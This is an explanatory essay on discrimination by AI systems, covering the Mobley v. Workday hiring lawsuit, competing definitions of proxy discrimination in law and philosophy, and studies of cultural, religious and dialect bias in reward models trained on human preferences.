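An opinion from the Justice Department can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Husch Blackwell explains that Title VII still contains the three steps, private plaintiffs can still sue under it, and states can enforce their own laws, some of which go further. The courts may still adopt the government's view. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, although Congress had amended that part to cover discriminatory results. The former EEOC leaders respond that *Callais* was about deliberate, race-based redistricting and has little to do with job tests.

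In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent private suit over AI, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools in Workday's hiring software unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that a software company could be liable as an "agent" of the employers who use its product, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing AI guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

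In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The federal retreat threatens the age claim less than the race claims, because the age claim rests on a separate age discrimination statute that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left alone. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal early her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under that statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

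The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the figures for the first step. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records because she found that Workday didn't control them, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Since Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, she did order it to produce the reports on its own workforce that the EEOC now proposes to abolish.

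One claim, brought by a plaintiff named Jill Hughes, concerns proxies. She alleges that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or, as HR Dive reported, interruptions in employment. A year off for cancer treatment is poor evidence of unreliability, though an employer might read the gap in a CV that way. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that Lin let this claim continue in June 2026, along with claims under California law. Under her ruling, California's statute can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

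The plaintiffs are now asking to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for March 2027. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that no evidence shows its AI scored these applicants. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

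If that description is right, a disparity at one employer may not exist at the next, and the plaintiffs will struggle to identify a single practice that harmed them all. They could still sue each employer separately, but that would cost much more. One of the disputed features compares an applicant's CV with the job posting, and the court has not yet considered whether a close match predicts good work.

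## When a neutral feature counts as a proxy for a group

Jill Hughes's claim against Workday depends on the idea that a gap in a CV can stand in for illness. Gaps do go along with illness, but they also go along with childbirth, redundancy and travel, and almost any fact about a person has some statistical connection to a protected trait. An employer can't ignore all of them. Courts, computer scientists and philosophers have therefore tried to say when a neutral feature is a proxy for a group and when it merely correlates with one. (The same feature can also be a proxy for a construct, as gaze was for honesty in the imaginary interview program.)

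If a bank bars its model from using postcodes, the model will use other features that carry much of the same information about race. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, called this the Proxy Problem and argued that discouraging the use of such features risks making judgements less accurate. She later raised the "hard proxy problem", which is that people need to know what makes a feature a proxy before they can remove proxies.

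### Four hard cases

The rival definitions agree on easy cases, such as a bank that refuses a district because black people live there. They disagree about these:

- **Postcode.** A hiring model uses applicants' postcodes to predict lateness. People who live far away do arrive late more often, but the city is segregated, so postcode also tracks race.
- **Vocabulary.** Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a model that judges applicants by the vocabulary in their letters. They assume that education widens people's vocabulary and weakens their religious belief. The model then rejects more religious applicants, although religion has no effect on anyone's vocabulary.
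- **Perfect proxy.** Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider a sentencing tool that never sees race but finds a combination of features that captures everything race could have told it about reoffending. Adding race would change nobody's score.
- **Wheelchair.** An employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, asks whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it.

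*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys existing definitions and breaks them into elements. The basic element is *capacity*, or how accurately a feature can reveal the group. Most definitions add *use*, meaning that the feature affects the model's output. Some add a condition about why the model uses the feature, or about whether the group ends up worse off. Tschantz concludes that the term has no single clear definition and covers several related worries.

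### Correlation alone

People who say that postcode is obviously a proxy for race usually mean only that the two correlate. Tschantz warns that this standard makes accusations too easy, because there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and find an association for almost any feature.

Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposed in 2026 that lawmakers set a numerical limit, and apply it to the model's decisions instead of its features. His measure is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one variable tells you about another. For a group G and a decision D it is

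I(G; D) = Σ p(g, d) · log₂[ p(g, d) / (p(g) · p(d)) ],

summed over every combination of group and decision. With two groups of equal size and two possible decisions, it runs from 0 bits, when the decision reveals nothing about the group, to 1 bit, when it reveals the group exactly. In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits. He suggests a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits. A developer that exceeded it would have to show a compelling interest and the lack of a less discriminatory design.

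The advantage for someone in Derek Mobley's position is that he wouldn't have to identify which of a hundred features caused the gap. But the measure behaves oddly when applied to other examples:

| Selected from each group | Ratio of selection rates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Swisher's model: 400 of 500 and 100 of 500 | 0.25 | 0.278 bits |
| The gaze program: 760 of 1,000 and 380 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.109 bits |
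| The warehouse test: 48 of 80 and 12 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.059 bits |
| A very selective firm: 50 of 1,000 and 5 of 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.016 bits |

The gaze program and the warehouse test have the same ratio but fall on opposite sides of the ceiling. The selective firm hires one group at ten times the rate of the other, yet it has the lowest score in the table because it rejects nearly everybody, so a rejection reveals little about an applicant's group. Swisher says that agencies could adjust the ceiling with experience, and that dividing by the entropy of the protected trait would put different models on one scale. For two groups of equal size that entropy is 1 bit, so the division would leave the selective firm's score unchanged. Any single ceiling low enough to flag the selective firm would also flag many harmless differences elsewhere.

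The wheelchair case is worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are disabled, ten of those use wheelchairs, and the employer rejects all ten and half of everyone else. Its decisions carry less than 0.001 bits of information about disability, so a firm with an open policy against wheelchair users would pass easily. Swisher's number is a new measure of disparity, an alternative to the four-fifths rule, and it can't show whether a feature is a proxy for a group.

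In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) avoids a fixed numerical threshold where he can. As Swisher summarises it, Fagan would compare the available tools and favour the one with the weakest total "proxy power", though he also suggests that lawmakers could develop caps over time.

### Influence on the decision

Photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but a model that checks whether two photographs show the same person doesn't necessarily treat people differently because of it. Weerts and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a feature isn't a proxy just because it can reveal someone's group. Datta and colleagues, whose definition Tschantz includes in his survey, count *proxy use* only when a feature is associated with the group and influences the output.

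The weakness of that definition is that it covers all four hard cases without distinguishing a model that uses vocabulary from one that uses postcodes or wheelchairs. Since most useful features have some association with a protected trait, the definition is better for identifying features to investigate than for establishing wrongdoing.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, narrow it in two ways. A feature F can be a proxy only if the protected trait is one of its causes, which rules out the vocabulary case. And the test of influence is an imagined experiment. The model is free of proxy discrimination through F if

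P(D | do(F = f)) = P(D | do(F = f′))

for any two values f and f′. The notation do(F = f) means that someone sets the feature to f by force, whatever would normally have determined it, and then lets the consequences follow.

Those consequences can also come through other features. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that selects CVs for programming jobs using degree subject and years of programming experience. Suppose the developers regard degree subject as a proxy for gender. Suppose also that a computer science degree gives people two extra years of experience, and the model adds three points for each year. Even if the model gives no weight to the degree itself, switching someone's degree to computer science raises their score by six points. Removing the degree from the model's inputs doesn't change that. To meet the definition, the model has to use the degree and subtract six points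 from computer science graduates. Of two applicants with equal experience, the one with the more relevant degree would then get the lower score, which many employers would find hard to accept.

The definition also depends on a choice. For Kilbertus and colleagues, a proxy is an effect of the protected trait that "we choose to label as a proxy". Their opposite label, *resolving variable*, is for a route from trait to decision that people accept as fair. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Someone who accepts choice of department as fair will see no discrimination against women, while someone who thinks schools steered girls towards certain subjects may see it in the same figures. In the hard case, postcode likewise counts as a proxy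 if the auditor labels it as one. That label embeds a value judgement. Such judgements are usually hidden in proxies, but this definition requires the auditor to write the judgement down.

### Where the predictive power comes from

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes a hypothetical life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to get genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership is linked to both genes and race, but Prince and Schwarcz argue that the insurer is almost certainly discriminating by proxy on genes and probably not on race. Membership predicts claims because members often have a family history of these cancers. It would no longer help the insurer predict claims if the insurer knew everyone's genetic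 risk, but it would be as useful as before if the insurer knew only everyone's race.

On their account, a practice with a disparate impact becomes proxy discrimination when its usefulness comes at least partly from its connection to the protected group. Statistically, a feature meets this condition if it loses predictive power when the model controls for the protected trait.

In the postcode case, two firms each have 500 employees from group A and 500 from group B. At both firms, 80% of A live near the office and 80% of B live far away. At the first firm, long journeys make people late. At the second, distance doesn't affect lateness, but supervisors report lateness more often when the employee is from B.

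| Recorded as late | A, near | A, far | B, near | B, far | Everyone near | Everyone far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Second firm | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 14% | 26% |

A model that isn't given group membership will use postcode at both firms. Among people of the same group, postcode still predicts lateness at the first firm but is useless at the second, where it worked only by distinguishing A from B. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers only the second firm. The definition also connects proxy discrimination to label bias, since the supervisors' reports gave the group its predictive power.

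Hellman objects that real postcodes reflect wealth and income as well as race, so they would still help a bank predict repayment after controlling for race. She concludes that Prince and Schwarcz would not count such a postcode as a proxy for race, although most people would. Her reading requires all of a postcode's predictive power to come from race. Under the words "at least in part", a postcode would count if controlling for race removed some of that power. But then most postcodes in segregated cities would count to some degree, and Prince and Schwarcz would still exempt a bank that could measure the same thing more directly with neutral data, such as income.

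They are less optimistic about traits like genes, which directly predict insurance claims. If the law bars a model from using such a trait and no other data captures the same information, they think proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable". Banning the obvious substitutes just leads the model to use less obvious ones.

### A history of discrimination

Johnson looks for the answer in the past. Philosophers use "intentional" for anything that is *about* something, as a belief or a map is, and her title says that proxies aren't intentional in the everyday sense but are in the philosophers' one. As Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, presented the argument in a talk, which she published as an article in 2025, it goes roughly like this:

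1. A model that sees only neutral features may still be deciding on the basis of race. If so, some of those features must be about race.
2. Correlation can't make a feature about race, because that reduces a meaningful connection to a statistical coincidence.
3. A decision-maker's deliberate plan can't be necessary either, because that asks for too much conscious thought.
4. What matters is the explanation of why the feature picks out these people and not others.
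5. If that explanation begins with discrimination against a group, the feature is a proxy for the group.

Postcode is therefore a proxy for race wherever discrimination created the segregation, even at the first firm, where it measures a real journey. Hellman points out that this theory requires no present correlation. If lenders once refused a district because black families lived there, and everyone has since moved, the district could still be a proxy for race as long as that refusal explains why a model gives it a lower score today.

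The step from 4 to 5 is the doubtful one, because a feature can also be about a group for reasons that have nothing to do with discrimination. Hellman's counterexample is a support group for people with a genetic disease. Families would join it even in a perfectly just society, yet membership seems a clear proxy for their genes. She also questions Johnson's method, which treats the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as a sign that the feature has a real connection to the group. That feeling may reflect which features the law should restrict rather than what the features are about.

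### Treating the feature as if it were the trait

Hellman thinks that different question is the one worth asking. Her argument has more steps:

1. People use "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional connections, and ordinary usage gives no reason to prefer one of them.
2. What people want to know is whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected trait.
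3. The answer depends on the practice. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting and names Paul to vote for her, Paul is her proxy. If the club's president names someone, that person isn't her proxy in any sense that matters, because a vote should express the voter's own choice.
4. For discrimination, the answer therefore depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits.
5. In Hellman's view, a person discriminates when someone's trait causes her to treat them differently, whether or not she is aware of it. The law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them.
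6. So a feature is a proxy if the trait affects the decision through it, and if using it expresses much the same thing as using the trait.

By this test, a hiring tool that marked down Wellesley graduates was using a proxy for sex, because people know that Wellesley is a women's college. A university that favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college is not using a proxy for race, even if it does so to admit more black students. Postcodes in lending fall in between, because many people know their history. Using a proxy in this sense isn't necessarily wrong, but the decision needs as strong a justification as one based openly on race.

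One can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Someone who thinks that discrimination means acting for a certain reason will conclude that only deliberate proxies count. Hellman accepts that, on this view, machine learning would contain almost no proxies.

Her own view works poorly for the proxies that machine learning is best at finding. A combination of 300 features has no public reputation, as Wellesley does, so it can hardly express anything while nobody knows what it tracks, which would give a company a reason not to find out.

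### Perfect proxies

Davies and Douglas address that difficulty with two imaginary towns. The people of Springfield hate everyone from Shelbyville but have never been there. They don't know that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is black, or that racism drove the black families out of Springfield generations ago. Then someone visits Shelbyville and brings back the news, and the hatred continues. Davies and Douglas argue that saying "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" then plausibly expresses racial disrespect, even from someone who hasn't heard the news. This would be much less clear if each town had only a small racial majority. Likewise, once people know that a sentencing tool contains a perfect proxy for race, using it might be as disrespectful as using race openly.

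The answer changes under other theories of why discrimination is wrong. If it is wrong because it punishes people for things they can't control, a perfect proxy may be no worse than an ordinary risk score that uses age. If it is wrong because of its objective outcomes, such as how many black defendants get long sentences, a perfect proxy is exactly as bad as using race, because both give every person the same score. An imperfect proxy can be worse than both. Suppose members of a group tend to be poor, which raises reoffending, but also have close families, which lowers it. A tool that measures only poverty will exaggerate the group's risk, which a perfect proxy would not do.

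Davies and Douglas conclude that hiding race from a tool may not make it any less morally wrong. This weakens an objection to methods that use race to correct a tool's scores, since the uncorrected tool may be just as objectionable.

Their definition has a problem, though. They call features a perfect proxy when adding race wouldn't improve the prediction. At the first firm in the lateness example, the group adds nothing once the model includes postcode, so postcode counts as a perfect proxy for the group, although it only measures the journey. At the second firm, the group would add a great deal, so postcode counts as an imperfect proxy, although it predicts lateness only by revealing the group. Prince and Schwarcz reach the opposite conclusions because they control for the group instead of the feature. Davies and Douglas's worry is much more convincing when the features also identify people's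 race, as the two towns do. But if the match is exact, neither method can show whether race or the town predicts the outcome.

### Features that are part of the group

All of these definitions treat the trait and the feature as separate, which is hard to do in the wheelchair case. The causal definition requires disability to cause wheelchair use, which makes little sense if using a wheelchair is part of what it is to be disabled. Prince and Schwarcz's test gives a strange result if the employer wants to predict who will need a ramp. Only wheelchair users need one, so the feature loses no predictive power after controlling for disability, and the employer appears to pass the test.

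Race raises the same difficulty. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant and US army veteran who applied for citizenship when the law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white, and the Supreme Court effectively answered no. Caste, ancestry and birthplace would look like proxies for race in a modern data set, but in its question, the appeals court treated them as grounds for deciding what race Thind was. A developer who promises to remove the racial part of such features assumes that race exists separately from them. Courts have also been inconsistent about what counts as a proxy, since they have called location and ancestry proxies for race but declined to say the same of certain hairstyles.

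Hellman argues that if a decision based on a proxy needs the same justification as one based on the trait, it doesn't matter in practice whether wheelchair use is the trait or a proxy for it.

Here is how the definitions compare. The third column assumes features that match race exactly.

| Definition | Postcode that measures commuting | Vocabulary and religion | Features that match race | Wheelchair use |
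|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information above a ceiling | If decisions divide the races enough | If decisions divide believers from others enough | If decisions follow the features closely | No |
| Association and influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal path through a labelled feature | If the auditor labels it | No | If race caused them and the auditor labels them | Only if it is separate from disability |
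| Predictive power from the trait | No | No | Impossible to tell | No, if the aim is to predict the need for a ramp |
| History of discrimination | If discrimination shaped who lives where | No | If discrimination produced the match | Perhaps, as ordinary discrimination |
| Same meaning as the trait | Close call | No | Probably, once people know | Yes |
| Deliberate choice | Only if chosen to sort by race | Only if chosen to sort by religion | Only if chosen to sort by race | Only if chosen to exclude disabled people |

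### What the law has chosen

The last row is now federal policy for lending. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that removed the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. The rule took effect on July 21. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), neutral criteria now violate the Act only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the final rule also covers credit scoring systems in more detail than the proposal did.

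Hellman quotes nearly the same words from a July 2025 memorandum by Attorney General Pam Bondi, which warned universities and other recipients of federal money against neutral criteria such as "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The word "advantaging" matters in both documents because it makes the definition depend on intent. A university that favours first-generation students to increase racial diversity has a provable intent, but a lender whose model learned to use postcodes without being told to may have none. The definition can therefore prohibit the university's policy while permitting the lender's model.

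In the Montgomery County case (No. 26-12), which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on October 19, 2026, the justices will decide whether challengers must show aggregate harm to their group. In Tschantz's terms, they will decide whether a bad result for the group has to accompany the intention. Suppose members of group A make up 30% of applicants to a selective school and win 60% of its places through an exam. The school then gives extra credit to pupils from poorer areas, partly to admit more of group B, and A's share falls to 45%. Whether group A has suffered aggregate harm depends on whether its new share is compared with its earlier share, which was a third higher, or with its share of applicants, which is still lower. If challengers don't have to show aggregate harm, a developer who changes a model's features to narrow a racial gap could face a claim from one rejected person whose group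 still does well.

State laws treat proxies differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The provision doesn't mention intention, but it leaves open what using a zip code *as a proxy* means. The first firm in the lateness example would say that it used zip codes as a proxy for distance. California's rules on automated hiring, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected trait. This definition requires only capacity, so vocabulary could qualify as easily as a zip code. But its breadth does less damage because using a proxy in California is unlawful only if it discriminates, and the employer can still raise a defence.

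In EU law, direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and an employer generally can't justify it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model discriminates directly if it contains a criterion inextricably linked to a protected trait and uses it to treat someone worse. The link has to be very close because there is hardly any defence. Unlike the vocabulary case, the wheelchair case looks like a strong candidate for direct discrimination.

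The American credit rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Greenberg Traurig notes that courts needn't defer to the CFPB's reading of the Act. It also reports that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders on the day the rule was published that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful.

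### What intention can mean for a learned model

The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for proving intent in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

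A lender could easily stay on the safe side of that line. Suppose its analysts discover that its model relies on a combination of features that picks out black applicants. The lender keeps the model because it predicts defaults well, and would be equally happy if the model did not have this effect, so it is acting in spite of the effect. If courts read the credit rule as the Supreme Court read the Constitution in *Feeney*, this lender would not have the required intention, even though it knew its model contained a proxy.

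People still choose an algorithm's data and write its instructions, so Swisher goes too far in calling the intent doctrine "essentially useless" for algorithms on the grounds that a statistical process has no intentions. Language models make some of those choices easier to prove. Swisher notes that prompts can introduce discrimination, and an employer that told a language model to prefer certain districts would leave a written record. But Davies and Douglas warn that people with racist motives may prefer proxies because they hide the motive. A manager who trained 50 models and kept the one that rejected the most black applicants might leave no record except a file of test results.

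In the ordinary case, nobody planned anything. Hellman mentions that some processes in a model may be enough like acting for a reason to count as doing so, but she doesn't pursue the idea. Tschantz's survey suggests a less ambitious approach. He looked for earlier work on the kind of "because" in "the model uses this feature because it reveals race", and found it only in accounts of functional explanation in evolutionary biology. People have hearts because hearts pump blood, though nobody intended it. In the same sense, training gave postcode a weight at the first firm because postcode measured distance, and at the second because it distinguished A from B.

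Those reasons differ, and the firms could find out which one applied by comparing employees from the same group. So "because of" can have a definite meaning for a learned model, even if we don't assume the model has a mind. But it describes how training worked, not what anyone wanted. A lender with a model like the second firm's would still comply with the federal credit rule, unless someone there had intended the model to work that way.

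## Human preferences and learned scores as rewards

A lender can train a model on recorded events, such as missed payments, but chatbot developers have no comparable record of whether an answer was helpful or honest. They rely instead on a reward model fitted to raters' choices. How well its scores measure helpfulness can depend on who the raters were, what instructions they had, and what text the model was trained on before it was fitted to their choices.

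### From choices to a score

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered so that it reads a prompt with an answer and produces a single number, r. They fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that half of raters will pick A. A one-point lead for A raises this to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting lead is about 1.1. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

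The reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, using whatever features correlated with the raters' choices. These may include length, tone and dialect as well as accuracy. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that the best models agree with a standard benchmark's verdicts more than 95% of the time. Like the accuracy of the imaginary hiring system, this figure can't reveal mistakes shared by everyone who supplied the verdicts.

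Local assumptions can enter at several stages. Raters bring their own idea of a good answer, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can seldom find out who the raters were. Written instructions add the developer's idea of a good answer. A rule against evasive answers, for instance, penalises an indirect refusal, which some people consider the polite way to say no. The developer also picks the topics, so the training data may include thousands of comparisons about job applications and none about wedding gifts. The underlying language model has also already been trained on a large part of the web, and may carry over assumptions from that text.

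Fitting a single score hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters come from community A and 40% from community B, and 80% of raters in A but only 30% in B choose a blunt answer over a tactful one. Overall, 60% choose the blunt answer, so its score is about 0.4 higher and the chatbot learns to be blunt with everybody. The gap would be the same if 60% of raters in each community had chosen the blunt answer. The score also doesn't reflect how strongly people felt, so a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority who find the answer rude.

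### Whose opinions score well

Elle, a computer scientist at Oxford, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle turned the scores into percentages:

share of answer a = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers).

A model that scores "agree" at 1 and "disagree" at 0 counts as 73% in agreement. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education most closely, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

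The models could produce this ranking without rewarding Southern opinions. A model that gave every answer nearly the same score would produce nearly equal percentages, which would best match whichever group was most evenly divided. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another more than most groups do, so they would rank low even if the model favoured no opinion.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, avoided this problem by making models choose between two written answers. They took statements from the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries, and had GPT-4o write answers reflecting opposite sides of each statement, then rewrite them to vary their length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They gave the resulting 165,888 comparisons to two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges.

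When given no information about the user, the six models mostly chose answers that treated God as unimportant, showed little national pride, and put self-expression ahead of economic and physical security. They disagreed more about abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. The researchers classified 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents as sharing this combination of secular values and an emphasis on self-expression, and 41% as combining traditional values with an emphasis on security.

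Most of the models also gave higher scores to long, formal and difficult answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured short ones. The evidence on confident answers is less clear. In their discussion, Ghate and colleagues say that five of the six models preferred them, but in their detailed results they report this preference only for GPT-4.1 Mini.

When an answer could match a user's values or their preferred style, but not both, the models matched the style more often than the values, by an average of 33 percentage points. For example, the choice for a religious user who liked short answers might be between a short secular answer and a long religious one.

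In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models with real users. They used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which more than 1,500 people from around the world rated the answers, and calculated how often each model ranked a pair of answers the same way the user did. The widest gap in agreement between religious groups ranged from 8 to 16 percentage points across the models, and the widest gap between genders from 1 to 6. Religion divides people into more and smaller groups, which makes a wide gap more likely by chance. But the religious differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine models, and the gender differences for only four.

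Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of various groups. Among the religious categories, non-religious answers scored highest. This fits the secular preference in the World Values Survey test, though the low scores for Muslim and Buddhist answers may partly reflect how GPT-4o imitates Muslims and Buddhists.

### What the base model contributes

The language model that developers start from, called the *base model*, can influence a reward model's scores even when the raters' choices are identical. An earlier study gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer. The same developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love",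 and the Llama model gave them to variations of "Freedom".

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this pattern was general. They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading open reward models and sorted the answers using psychologists' word lists. *Agency* words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "family", concern relationships. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

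To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. They treated the difference between two models as a reward:

implicit reward for a word = β × log(probability in Llama / probability in Gemma) + a constant.

This reward would turn Gemma into Llama if someone trained Gemma on it, and β sets its scale. The researchers gave less weight to words that neither model was likely to use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The same difference between agency and communion words appeared in versions not trained on human preferences.

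They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off, and the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that may not be enough in other cases, since models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

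The experiments show that a reward model's scores can reflect preferences its raters never expressed. A developer who trains a reward model on 20,000 comparisons collected in Nairobi will get scores that mix the raters' preferences with the base model's biases. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and a higher score for "freedom" than for "love" doesn't identify a particular community's values.

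### Unfamiliar topics and superficial cues

Even well-chosen raters can't teach a model about customs that never come up in the prompts. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models' knowledge of customs. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each in its own language. A reward model has to pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%.

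Models did best on safety and worst on values. The value questions come from the World Values Survey, and the benchmark bases its correct answers on public opinion in each country. A model can therefore lose marks for choosing an answer that many people in that country would accept.

Reward models' CARB scores predict how chatbots trained with them perform on cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one chatbot with 17 different reward models and found that differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results. Scores on a benchmark that other researchers had translated from English accounted for less than 10%. A question translated into Vietnamese is still about whatever interested its English-speaking author.

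Some models also judged cultural answers by superficial cues. The researchers took 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish customs and changed either the custom or something superficial, such as the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best models' scores responded mainly to changes in the custom. The weaker models' scores responded more to the superficial changes, so a chatbot trained on those scores might learn to mention China often without learning much about Chinese customs.

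### African American Language

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models work as well on African American Language as on what linguists call White Mainstream English. They used rules for grammar and spelling to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American Language. All 17 reward models became less accurate, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt left out "is", as speakers of the dialect often do.

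The models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer than to its translation, even when the prompt was in African American Language. The translations may partly explain this. African American Language speakers rated social media posts rewritten with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English and nine to African American Language. These texts had no prompts and were mostly tweets, so they weren't a good test of chatbot answers either.

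Later evidence is also mixed. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words from African American Language than to mainstream ones. In full answers to reasoning problems, the dialect lowered scores for some tasks and models but not others. The evidence of bias against the dialect is stronger for language models in general. In Elle's tests, every family of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately on questions in African American Language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models gave mainstream continuations a higher probability even after a sentence in the dialect.

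Choosing a base model from another country probably wouldn't help avoid bias against speakers of African American Language. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) covers ten language models from American, European, East Asian and Middle Eastern developers. All ten associated these speakers with more negative adjectives in a scenario about roommates, and nine did so in a scenario about neighbours. The most likely common source is the web text that all these developers use.

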